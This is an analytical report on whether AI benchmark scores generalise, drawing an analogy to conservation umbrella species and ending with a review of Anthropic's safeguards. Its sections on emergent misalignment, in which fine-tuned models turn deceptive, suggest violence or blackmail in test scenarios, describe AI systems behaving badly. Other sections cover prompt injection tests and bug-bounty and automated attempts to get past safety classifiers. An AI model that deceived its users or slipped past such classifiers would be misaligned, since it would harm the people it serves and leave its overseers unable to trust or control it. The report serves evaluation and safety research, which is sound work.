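One factor can often match three correlations by luck, but it is less likely to match many. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the 66 correlations between 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard of July 2026. The sample was 96 model configurations, including some models at more than one effort setting. All 66 correlations were positive, averaging 0.79, and a single weighted combination of the benchmarks accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

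Zhu also hid the scores for each of the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools, and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a more detailed summary with three factors explained 81%.

Other collections of scores show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models to one factor. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. In a smaller set of benchmarks, it found that scores correlated almost as strongly between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding (median 0.68), as between tests of the same kind (median 0.79).

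The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, in which one component captured about half the variation in scores. Many of the models had no score on many of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimated scores. A second, much smaller component separated models that are good at acting as agents from models that are good at mathematics and vision, and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

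Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. It may be "deep", meaning one underlying ability improves performance on everything, or "contingent", meaning developers work separately on coding, mathematics and everything else customers want, so all the scores rise together. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

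Whether the factor is deep or contingent affects how well test results predict untested dangers. If it is deep, a model that improves at coding and chemistry will probably also improve at planning a poisoning, even if nobody trained it to. If it is contingent, the dangerous skill may improve more slowly, or it may improve suddenly when a developer happens to train the model on something similar. The benchmarks in these studies mostly measure ordinary skills, so the results don't show which would happen.

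### How the choice of models changes a correlation

The correlation between results on two tests depends on how much the tested models differ. In the invented example, suppose the researchers keep only the best current models, which vary half as much in general capability as the full set. Everything else about the tests stays the same.

| Pair of tests | Correlation, all models | Variance explained | Correlation, best models | Variance explained |
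|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and biology | 0.81 | 66% | 0.52 | 27% |
| Biology and honesty | 0.27 | 7% | 0.11 | 1% |

The correlations shrink because the models now differ less in what the tests measure in common, while the differences specific to each test are as large as before. Developers and regulators mostly have to make decisions about the best current models, and the relevant figures for those models are in the right-hand columns.

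Scores on a safety test can also vary little because nearly every model passes. On one set of harmful prompts described in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 out of 1. Scores that vary this little can hardly correlate with scores on other tests, even if the behaviours being tested are closely linked.

A shared trend over time can make unrelated skills look correlated. Suppose four models from 2024 take a chess test and a translation test. Their pairs of scores are 20 and 20, 20 and 30, 30 and 20, and 30 and 30, so the scores are uncorrelated. Four models from 2026 have the same pairs of scores plus 50 points on each test, so within that year the scores are also uncorrelated. But across all eight models the correlation is 0.96, because both scores were low in 2024 and high in 2026.

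Epoch AI warns that its correlations partly reflect models improving over time. Its scores for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu removed the time trend, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

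Removing the trend also removes real progress, so neither figure is simply the correct one. The trend is useful for comparing a new model with one from two years ago, but not for choosing between two models released in the same month. It also doesn't help evaluators notice when a model has suddenly become much better at one thing than at everything else, which is the case they most need to catch.

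### Safety tests that measure capability

Some tests described as safety tests largely measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed that many safety benchmarks, though not all, rank models in much the same order as a general capability score. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by topic, dropped eight that ranked models unreliably, and checked whether tests of the same topic put the models in the same order. Capability tests consistently did, but safety tests often didn't. For topics such as bias and refusing harmful requests, some pairs of tests had correlations of zero or below. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed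 more strongly with capability tests than with one another.

Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, the test of social bias that supplied many of the questions in the previous section, tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. A good score may therefore mean only that the model reasons well. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ is often the only bias score developers report for a new commercial model.

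How researchers score a test also matters. Desai and colleagues found that shared use of an AI judge predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared topic did. A correlation between a fraud test and a self-harm test, for example, might therefore come from the judge that scored both rather than from anything about the models.

### Agreement between tests of propensity

Tests of propensity give similar results when they measure nearly the same behaviour. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight safety benchmarks across the 134 models with complete scores. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89.

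Safety had no general factor comparable to the one for capability. One factor explained only 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so a model's readiness to refuse a request for a bomb recipe did not predict whether it would repeat a common falsehood.

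The more often models refused harmful requests, the more often they tended to refuse harmless ones that looked harmful, with correlations of about −0.7 between the two kinds of safety score. The contextual harm factor may be partly an effect of scoring, since the two benchmarks that define it are the only ones in the set scored by searching the answers for particular phrases.

These benchmarks mostly test what a model writes, but agents can also do harm by using tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of agent safety, including three on which the same 18 models had scores. AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks with several steps. InjecAgent tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize unsafe actions in records of what other agents did.

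Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A strong correlation between two safety tests in a handful of models will therefore probably disappear fairly often when more models are added.

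Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm but the second worst at resisting prompt injection. On R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it is incompetent. Llama might score as less safe on AgentHarm if its developer improved only its ability to use tools.

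Wang and colleagues also checked whether the three tests predict results on other measures. The table shows correlations with success at retail tasks, with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and with resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The figures for the safety tests are adjusted for general knowledge, measured by two academic exams. A higher score always means the model is more capable or safer.

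| Predictor | Retail tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |

General knowledge predicted success at retail tasks, as the general factor would suggest, but not safety. The correlation between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the sample to 40 models. Of the nine correlations for the safety tests, only the one between AgentHarm and resisting jailbreaks was statistically significant. AgentHarm scores explained about half of the variation in jailbreak resistance, but both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. AgentHarm scores explained only about 2% of the variation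 in blackmail and leaks.

The other eight correlations may not be zero. With about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so it could have missed a moderate link between, for example, recognising unsafe actions and avoiding blackmail.

Wang and colleagues found that a model's developer predicted its behaviour better than the model's general knowledge did. After adjusting for knowledge, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. These figures rest on only a few models per developer, but they suggest that propensities depend heavily on each company's training choices, which a capability score doesn't capture.

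### The May 2026 study of agent safety rankings

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion with newer models. They scored 12 models on AgentHarm, the prompt injection tests InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. Eleven had scores on all four.

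Li and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every item has the same average rank. Four unrelated rankings give 0.25 on average. Their result was 0.10, and they concluded that the rankings agreed no better than random ones.

Two features of the scores weaken this conclusion. On InjecAgent, ten of the 12 models tied for first by resisting every attack, so that test barely ranks them. On AgentDojo, every attack succeeded against three leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which is surprising because the same three resisted all 50 attacks on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues think the vulnerability is real, partly because the rankings were consistent across most of AgentDojo's settings. But the rankings would be just as consistent if the scores had been reversed by mistake.

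Recalculating W from the published scores for the 11 models, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises it to about 0.56, partly because Grok 4.20 would then be the least safe on all four tests. On its own, the study is therefore weak evidence that agent safety rankings disagree. The results from Wang and colleagues are better evidence because they cover more models and don't depend on the doubtful AgentDojo scores.

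### Emergent misalignment

Comparing different models can't show whether a change that worsens one behaviour in a model also worsens others. Even if two safety tests rank 20 models in unrelated orders, a bad batch of training data could lower a model's score on both. Experiments on emergent misalignment test for such shared effects directly.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The security flaws alone were not enough to cause the harmful answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training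 examples were secure code, or insecure code presented as educational.

Even that model gave misaligned answers only some of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues reported a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected for interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with different training data, including bad medical advice and examples of models cheating at tasks. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside those subjects. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 6%, because such rates depend on the questions, the AI judge and the score at which researchers call an answer misaligned.

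Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. In GPT-4o, training on insecure code raised the rate of deception by 23 percentage points. Besides GPT-4o, the effect was reliable in only two models, which became misaligned in both of two training runs. Three more did so in one run. The two reliable open models each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. If size is the reason, the effect is more likely in the large models that developers worry about most.

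The misalignment also appeared late in training, after the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. In five of seven cases, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping the training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task.

Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread in this way. One explanation is that a model has something like a latent bad character, which the training strengthens. A single such character would cause many bad behaviours, so it could make results on tests of different propensities correlate, as general capability does for tests of different skills.

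Results from Domingues and colleagues count against the simplest version of the idea that results on one risk test predict results on another. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of harmful or odd data and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and help with weapons. They compared each model with its state before fine-tuning and left out questions on the subject of the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviours had become worse. Earlier work they cite found that training on insecure code tends to make a model seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice makes it give directly harmful recommendations.

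A developer that notices after a round of training that a model has begun to cheat on coding tasks has good reason to test for deception and other bad behaviour too. The absence of cheating is only weak evidence that the model won't deceive, because bad behaviour spreads inconsistently from one task to others even when researchers try to make it spread. Most experiments that try to cause this spread also train a model on only one narrow kind of data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that this is a poor stand-in for the full training of a commercial model, which would mix any bad examples with many good ones.

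### What a low score can rule out

General capability predicts particular skills about as well as counts of genera predict counts of species, but both relationships can arise partly because the two measures overlap. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks used to calculate it. Zhu's 77% is more convincing because the average excluded the benchmark it was used to predict.

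AI researchers have less reason than biologists to assume that a relationship between test results holds in cases they haven't tested. A dangerous skill may depend on the same training as ordinary coding and science, or it may need something else.

If the relationship does extend to dangerous skills, developers can use a general capability score to rule out those skills in weak models, but not in models near a threshold. The average error in Zhu's predictions was about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Suppose a developer predicts that a model is one standard deviation below the level at which it could plan a cyberattack. If the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution, the chance that the model has reached that level is about 2%. If the prediction is only half a standard deviation below, the chance is about 15%, and the developer would need to test the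 model's ability to plan a cyberattack directly.

The EU Code lets a developer skip an external evaluation based partly on light benchmarks. This is reasonable where the risk depends on capability, the new model is clearly weaker than the old one, and its developer hasn't specially trained it in the dangerous skill. It is much less reasonable for propensities, because a weaker model may be more willing to deceive its user, and a good score on refusing harmful requests is a poor predictor of deception. For propensities, the evidence supports substituting one test for another only when both measure almost the same behaviour.

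## When managing land for one species helped or harmed others

A low score on one AI test is weak evidence about many other dangers, but work to reduce one danger might still reduce others. Correlations between tests can't show whether this umbrella claim is true. Most field tests in conservation record only where species live, but for two famous umbrella species, the greater sage-grouse and the giant panda, researchers have also studied how other species fared.

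### How much habitat the sage-grouse shares

The greater sage-grouse is a large ground-nesting bird of western North America that depends on sagebrush, a slow-growing shrub. It uses different areas over the year, so protecting it means protecting a lot of land. *Assessing Global Efforts in the Selection of Vertebrates as Umbrella Species* (2023) found 213 land vertebrates that scientists had recommended as umbrella species, of which the sage-grouse was the most studied.

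The law also helped make the sage-grouse an umbrella species. Campaigners petitioned at least seven times to have the bird listed under the US Endangered Species Act, and western states wanted to avoid a listing. In 2008 Wyoming's governor ordered limits on energy development and other disturbance in "core areas" near the birds' display grounds (Spence, Beck and Gregory, 2017, *Probability of lek collapse is lower inside sage-grouse Core Areas*). These areas cover about 62,000 square kilometres, roughly a quarter of the state. In 2015 the federal government decided against listing the bird, mainly because of new rules like these.

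Carlisle, Keinath and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying holes in the greater sage-grouse conservation umbrella*, measured how much habitat the sage-grouse core areas protect for 52 other species of conservation concern. The areas contain 82% of Wyoming's sage-grouse, but only 0 to 63% of each other species' habitat. The researchers also used computers to generate reserves of the same size without regard for sage-grouse. Andelman and Fagan had not made this comparison with randomly placed land. The real reserve did better than the generated ones for only 12 of the 52 species.

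Those 12 include the sagebrush sparrow and the sage thrasher, two songbirds that need sagebrush as much as the grouse does. The reserve gave poor protection to the Wyoming pocket gopher, which lives only in Wyoming. According to SweetwaterNOW's *UW Researchers Study How Well Greater Sage Grouse Habitat Protects Other Species*, the core areas cover about 20% of the gopher's habitat, and the simulated reserves covered twice as much. In general, the reserve worked best for other birds, species closely tied to sagebrush and species with widespread habitat.

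Larger reserves protected other species better, whichever species they were designed for. *Different Data for Different Goals* compared plans made for several sagebrush species and found that the plan for sage-grouse protected the others best, largely because it covered more land. It covered more land because of the kind of data used for the grouse, not because the bird needs more space.

### Songbird numbers inside and outside the core areas

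A map can show that a thrasher lives in a core area, but not whether it is better off there. Dinkins and Beck (2019), in *Comparison of conservation policy benefits for an umbrella and related sagebrush-obligate species*, compared population trends from 1996 to 2013 in two regions of Wyoming, using counts of grouse at display grounds and a national survey of breeding birds.

Sage-grouse outside the core areas declined steadily relative to those inside. The three songbirds in the study (the sage thrasher, the sagebrush sparrow and Brewer's sparrow) did no better inside the core areas than outside. Two of them are among the 12 species whose habitat the reserve covers unusually well, so good coverage on the map did not lead to better population trends.

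Dinkins and Beck had only 34 bird survey routes, and most of their counts predate the 2008 order. Wyoming also drew the core areas around land that already had many grouse and little development, so the policy alone doesn't explain the grouse's better trend there. Unlike the grouse, the songbirds migrate long distances. If many die on migration or in winter, limits on drilling in Wyoming would do little to prevent those deaths.

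### What happened when managers cut the sagebrush

Managers protect land for an umbrella species, and they also intervene more heavily by altering the land to suit it. Young sage-grouse eat insects and soft plants, and in summer their mothers take them to places with fewer shrubs. Managers have therefore long mowed, burned or sprayed sagebrush to create such places.

In early 2014 a group of organisations mowed 489 hectares of sagebrush in central Wyoming, in 149 patches, with the blades set at about 25 centimetres. Ecologists surveyed songbirds on this land and on similar unmowed land nearby in 2013, before the mowing, and again in 2014 and 2015. This design separates the effect of mowing from the effects of weather and other changes common to both areas. Suppose the number of thrashers rises from 10 to 12 on the unmowed land and falls from 10 to 6 on the mowed land. The mowed land would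 probably also have had 12 thrashers without mowing, so a 50% fall is a better estimate of the effect than the 40% fall found by comparing the mowed land before and after.

The ecologists made 560 counts and monitored 812 nests. The table shows the change in abundance after this correction and the share of nests in the mowed plots that were inside the patches.

| Songbird | Change in abundance | Nests within the patches before mowing | Nests within the patches after mowing |
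|---|---|---|---|
| Sage thrasher | Down 48% | 24% | None |
| Brewer's sparrow | No clear change | 22% | None |
| Vesper sparrow | No clear change | 31% | 54% |

Sage thrashers and Brewer's sparrows nest in the shrubs, and both stopped nesting in the mowed patches. Sage thrashers declined, but the size of the decline is uncertain (95% interval 16% to 68%). Brewer's sparrow numbers held steady overall but were about 7% lower for every additional tenth of the surrounding land that had been mowed. Vesper sparrows, which nest on the ground and like open country, moved into the patches, and their chicks weighed almost 9% more than chicks on unmowed land.

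So one action for one umbrella species harmed two songbirds and helped a third on the same land. The harm was local, since thrashers and Brewer's sparrows kept nesting in the shrubs between the patches, and their nests there survived about as well as nests elsewhere. Between 1994 and 2012 managers treated less than 3% of a large part of the core areas this way, so the benefit of keeping drilling rigs off the rest could easily outweigh the loss. But sagebrush grows back slowly, and the patches may be useless to shrub-nesting birds for decades.

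The mowing that took nesting habitat from the thrashers does not seem to help the grouse it was meant for. In a nine-year experiment in central Wyoming, researchers mowed some sagebrush, treated some with herbicide and tracked the grouse. The Wildlife Society's *Treating sagebrush doesn't aid sage grouse* reports that the birds did not benefit and slightly avoided the treated ground. WyoFile's *Wyoming research challenges benefits, highlights pitfalls of mowing and spraying sagebrush* adds that the vegetation rose and fell with the weather in the same way on treated and untreated land.

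### Who shares the giant panda's reserves

Judging by maps, protecting giant panda habitat appears to be an excellent way to protect other species too. In *China's endemic vertebrates sheltering under the protective umbrella of the giant panda*, Li and Pimm (2016) mapped the forest mammals, birds and amphibians found only in China and marked the richest 5% of the land as centres for these species. More than 96% of panda habitat overlapped the centres. China's national panda reserves contained all but one of the species whose ranges overlap with the panda's. Scientific American's *Giant Panda Conservation Also Helps Other Unique Species in China* reports that 70% of these forest mammals, 70% of the birds and 31% of the amphibians live within the panda's range.

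The 96% is a share of the panda's habitat, not of the centres, so money spent on panda land is well placed, but that land may not include most of what needs protecting. Li and Pimm list 14 mammals, 20 birds and 82 amphibians that still lack adequate protection, many of them in mountains with no pandas or national reserves.

Four years later, Sheng Li of Peking University and his collaborators published a much less favourable result in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. They compared baseline surveys of four large carnivores in the panda's range, made from the 1950s to the 1970s, with images from almost 8,000 camera stations set between 2008 and 2018. The percentages below are from Peking University's *Retreat of large carnivores in the giant panda distribution range* (2020), and the underlying numbers of protected areas are from Faunalytics' *Success For One Does Not Equal Success For All*.

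| Carnivore | Protected areas where it once lived | Areas where cameras still found it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 42 | 8 | 81% |
| Snow leopard | 8 | 5 | 38% |
| Wolf | 26 | 6 | 77% |
| Dhole (a wild dog) | 43 | 2 | 95% |

Only one protected area still had all four. Over the same decades, the panda recovered enough for the International Union for Conservation of Nature to move it from "endangered" to "vulnerable" in 2016.

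The two studies are compatible. Li and Pimm would not have counted the four carnivores, because none of them lives only in China, and a map of where species live today can't show those that have already disappeared.

Sheng Li attributes the carnivores' decline mainly to a lack of space. The Jakarta Post's *Leopards, wolves vanishing from panda conservation areas* (2020) reports that a panda's home range is at most about 13 square kilometres, while the carnivores can roam over more than 100. A typical panda reserve of 300 to 400 square kilometres could hold more than 20 of the largest panda ranges side by side, but only three or four carnivore ranges, which is far too few for a lasting population. Poaching, logging and disease also contributed, according to the study.

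A later national survey raises some doubt about how much of the loss is due to reserve size. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread range contraction of carnivores in protected areas of China*, made a similar comparison for 85 protected areas. Carnivores had disappeared from 59% of the places where earlier surveys recorded them, and hoofed animals from 37%. But larger protected areas had not lost significantly fewer species. He and colleagues put more weight on history, including mid-twentieth-century campaigns against large carnivores, whose populations never recovered. Perhaps nearly all the reserves are too small for a leopard population, in which case differences in size among them would matter little.

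The national figures also provide a rough baseline for the panda reserves. Dholes vanished from 91% of their former sites in the national survey and from 95% in the panda's range, so they seem to have fared about as badly in panda reserves as in other protected areas in China. Neither study compares reserves with unprotected land, where the carnivores may have done even worse. Some of the old records may also predate the reserves, so not every loss can be attributed to them.

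### Shared threats and opposite needs

An action helps another species only if it removes something that was holding that species back. Suppose pandas and leopards live in the same valley and both are declining by 10% a year. Logging causes nine percentage points of the pandas' decline and hunting causes one. For leopards, logging causes two points and hunting causes eight. A reserve then stops all the logging but none of the hunting.

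| After 20 years | Pandas left | Leopards left |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 12% | 12% |
| Reserve that stops logging | 82% | 19% |

The overlap is complete for both species, so the reserve would get a perfect score in a study of maps, even though it saves most of the pandas but hardly any of the leopards.

Managing land for the grouse has also helped sagebrush songbirds. Conifers are spreading into sagebrush country and crowding out the shrubs, which harms the grouse and other birds of open sagebrush, so managers cut the trees down for the grouse. Great Basin Fire Science Exchange's *Sagebrush songbirds benefit from conifer removal* reports that sage thrashers, Brewer's sparrows and vesper sparrows all raised more young where managers had done this. The mowing experiment involved the same three songbirds, with the grouse again as the umbrella species. Cutting conifers removed a threat the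 songbirds shared with the grouse, while mowing removed the shrubs that two of the songbirds nest in.

Species with little else in common can also share threats. In New Zealand, conservationists trap and poison introduced predators to protect a few well-known birds, and other native species survive or breed better as a result.

More protection for an umbrella species can leave less room for species with opposing needs. In California's Sierra Nevada, managers have favoured dense, mature forest for the California spotted owl. Burnett and Roberts (2015) surveyed 81 bird species inside and outside the owl's management areas in *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Conservation Umbrella of Spotted Owl Management Areas*. Seventeen were less likely to occur inside them, and seven were more likely. The owls had already chosen these places, so this doesn't prove that managing for owls drove the 17 species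 away, but growing more such forest would probably not suit those species.

Whether seven gains and 17 losses make a species a poor umbrella depends on which birds gained or lost and how rare they are. In *Reconciling opposite conclusions in umbrella species evaluation*, Micheletti, Stewart and colleagues (2025) note that there are no standard criteria for this judgement, and that studies of the boreal caribou have reached opposite conclusions about its value as an umbrella species.

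### Tigers, deer and snares in Sumatra

The difference between overlap and benefit can also favour an umbrella species. In *Selecting umbrella species as mammal biodiversity indicators in tropical forest*, Ardiantiono, Deere and colleagues (2024) set cameras at 212 sites in the Leuser Ecosystem, the largest rainforest left on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. They used 18,102 nights of images to estimate where each of 23 medium and large mammal species lived. They then tested how well eight candidate umbrella species tracked four measures of the whole group: how widespread its members were, how many species there were, how varied their traits were, and how varied their ancestry was.

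Sambar deer and clouded leopards came out best. Tigers and rhinoceroses, the only two of the 23 species that the national park monitors, were among the worst. In Leuser, tigers live mostly in the hills and mountains, while mammals in general are more common lower down, where sambar deer live. An earlier study of the whole island had ranked the tiger first among four charismatic species, but it relied on expert models of suitable habitat instead of local records.

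Ardiantiono and colleagues call these animals umbrellas, but they tested how well the animals indicate where other mammals live. They suggest that hunting may be one reason tigers and rhinos are missing from places where other mammals live. Managers who want to know where a park's mammals are should watch the deer. Money spent on tigers may still help other species, because poachers' snares catch many kinds of animal. A ranger who clears snares from a hillside to save a tiger may also save a sambar deer, even if tigers are a poor guide to where most deer live. To find out, researchers would need to use the same design as for the mowing, counting deer before and after patrols begin, in forest with patrols and in similar forest without them.

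## Whether safeguards built for one AI threat protect against others

Some AI safeguards may protect against several threats, while others work only against the threat their developer designed them for. Anthropic claimed that safeguards often generalise partially but gave no figures. It has, however, described its protections against chemical and biological weapons in enough detail to tell which ones might also work against other threats.

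### The protections against chemical and biological weapons

The table lists the main protections in Anthropic's February report. Most of them support classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations as they happen and block answers that would help someone make a weapon. The last column is based on what each protection acts on, not on measurements.

| Protection | What Anthropic does | Likely reach beyond these weapons |
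|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Blocks dangerous answers in chemistry and biology | Little, without new training |
| Access rules | Vets customers whose work requires an exemption from the classifiers | The vetting process could serve other subjects |
| Bug bounty | Pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding a general way past the classifiers | The method could serve other subjects, but the test questions are all about biology |
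| Threat intelligence | Searches for traded bypasses and leaked access keys | Depends on what the searchers look for |
| Security for model weights | Makes the files that contain a model hard to steal | Any misuse that begins with a stolen model |

Securing a model's weights protects against the widest range of threats, because it stops thieves whatever they plan to do with the model. Anthropic's safety policy mentions weight theft in its recommendations for three of its four thresholds, all except the one for sabotage by the model itself.

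But security strong enough for one threat may be too weak for another. In February, Anthropic believed most attackers would struggle to steal its models, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that assessment. That security may be enough against a lone amateur who wants a known weapon. A team designing a new weapon, however, might be backed by a government. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 acknowledges that a determined state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's full biological abilities.

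Weight security also doesn't stop customers from misusing a model. They need an account, so monitoring accounts can catch many kinds of misuse. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over several requests. Those records include requests from people committing fraud as well as people trying to build weapons.

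One threat intelligence team investigated all seven areas of misuse in Anthropic's September report, from hacking to fraud. All but one of the cases involved models less capable than Fable or Mythos. This is at most weak evidence that the newer models' safeguards work, because Fable was on general release for less than three months of the period the report covers, which left little time for people to misuse it.

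The bug bounty is narrower, because its entrants all try to get answers to the same eight biology questions. Anthropic thinks many of the bypasses they find exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may block others that nobody has reported. In 2026 Anthropic compared the best human entries with an automated system for finding weaknesses. Across the eight questions and three versions of the classifiers, the system matched or beat the best entry in all 24 cases, and it took a day or two instead of weeks or months. Anthropic could presumably use the same system on classifiers for other subjects. But the eight questions stand in for every dangerous question in biology, and success on them is only weak evidence about the others.

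### How Claude Fable 5 blocks requests by subject

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is for a small group of vetted partners, and Fable 5 is for everyone else. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic wanted to block dangerous uses before general release. Anthropic's recent models already had biology classifiers, but these could not replace classifiers trained on hacking.

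The new cyber classifiers work in two stages. A simple detector checks the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic based this design on its earlier classifiers for biology, but their protection didn't extend to hacking, so it had to collect examples of harmful hacking conversations and train the new classifiers on them.

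In one set of hacking tests, the cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. When they block a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. On the same tests, the newer model, Mythos 5, completed 78% of the possible steps towards a working attack when run without the classifiers, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8. The classifiers therefore remove the extra hacking help Mythos 5 would give, but users can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would give.

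Even within biology, the existing classifiers, which covered known weapons, were not enough for Fable 5. Anthropic added broader ones because it worried the model could help expert teams develop new weapons.

The switch to an older model works separately for each subject. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the latter of which also covers Opus 5.5.

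| Subject of the request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | Switches to Opus 4.8 | Switches to Opus 4.8 | Switches to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both helpful and harmful uses | No switch | Switches to Opus 5 | Switches to Opus 5 |
| Building advanced language models | No switch | Switches to Opus 5 | Switches to an Opus model |
| Distillation | Blocks the request | Blocks the request | Switches to an Opus model |

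Opus 5.5 has the biology switch because it is more capable in biology than Opus 5. Anthropic therefore adds a classifier for a subject only when it notices that a model is too capable in it. If a model became dangerously good at something nobody had tested, this process would not add a classifier for it.

The last two rows show that a classifier for one subject can still protect against several threats. thezvi points out that a copy made by distillation may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Preventing distillation therefore helps against any misuse of the copy.

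Anthropic introduced the classifiers that cover building language models because it was worried about speeding up other developers. Its system card also lists them among the reasons Fable 5 is unlikely to sabotage those developers' research, since they make the model less useful for that research. It is plausible that the classifiers reduce both threats, because both require another developer to use Fable 5 for research, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much they reduce either.

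### Harms outside the four subjects

The ticket reseller from the first section probably wouldn't need to evade the cyber classifiers to get past them. Anthropic lists "purchase automation" among the activities these classifiers are not meant to block, along with theft from cryptocurrency wallets and scams that don't involve malware. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of these activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which are which.

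None of the four subjects includes manipulation, influence operations or self-harm. Anthropic has other protections that apply more widely, such as usage rules and training its models to refuse harmful requests. Still, Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and the underlying model responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic addressed most of these worse responses by changing the instructions the model receives in the Claude app. Businesses that build products on the model write their own instructions, so the change may not have reached their users.

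Hash matching, one of the safeguards against child sexual abuse material, is extremely narrow. It compares an uploaded file with the digital fingerprints of known images, so it can't recognise a new image. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from hash matching. To cover new examples of the same harm, Anthropic needed a second safeguard, a classifier for images with no known match, which accounted for another 2,018 reports.

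### Eleven months without biology classifiers

A safeguard also has to run everywhere people can use the model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback, a gap that led the company to raise its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". Citing the August Risk Report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The same fault stopped the system from recording conversations that the classifiers would have flagged, so two protections that looked separate failed together.

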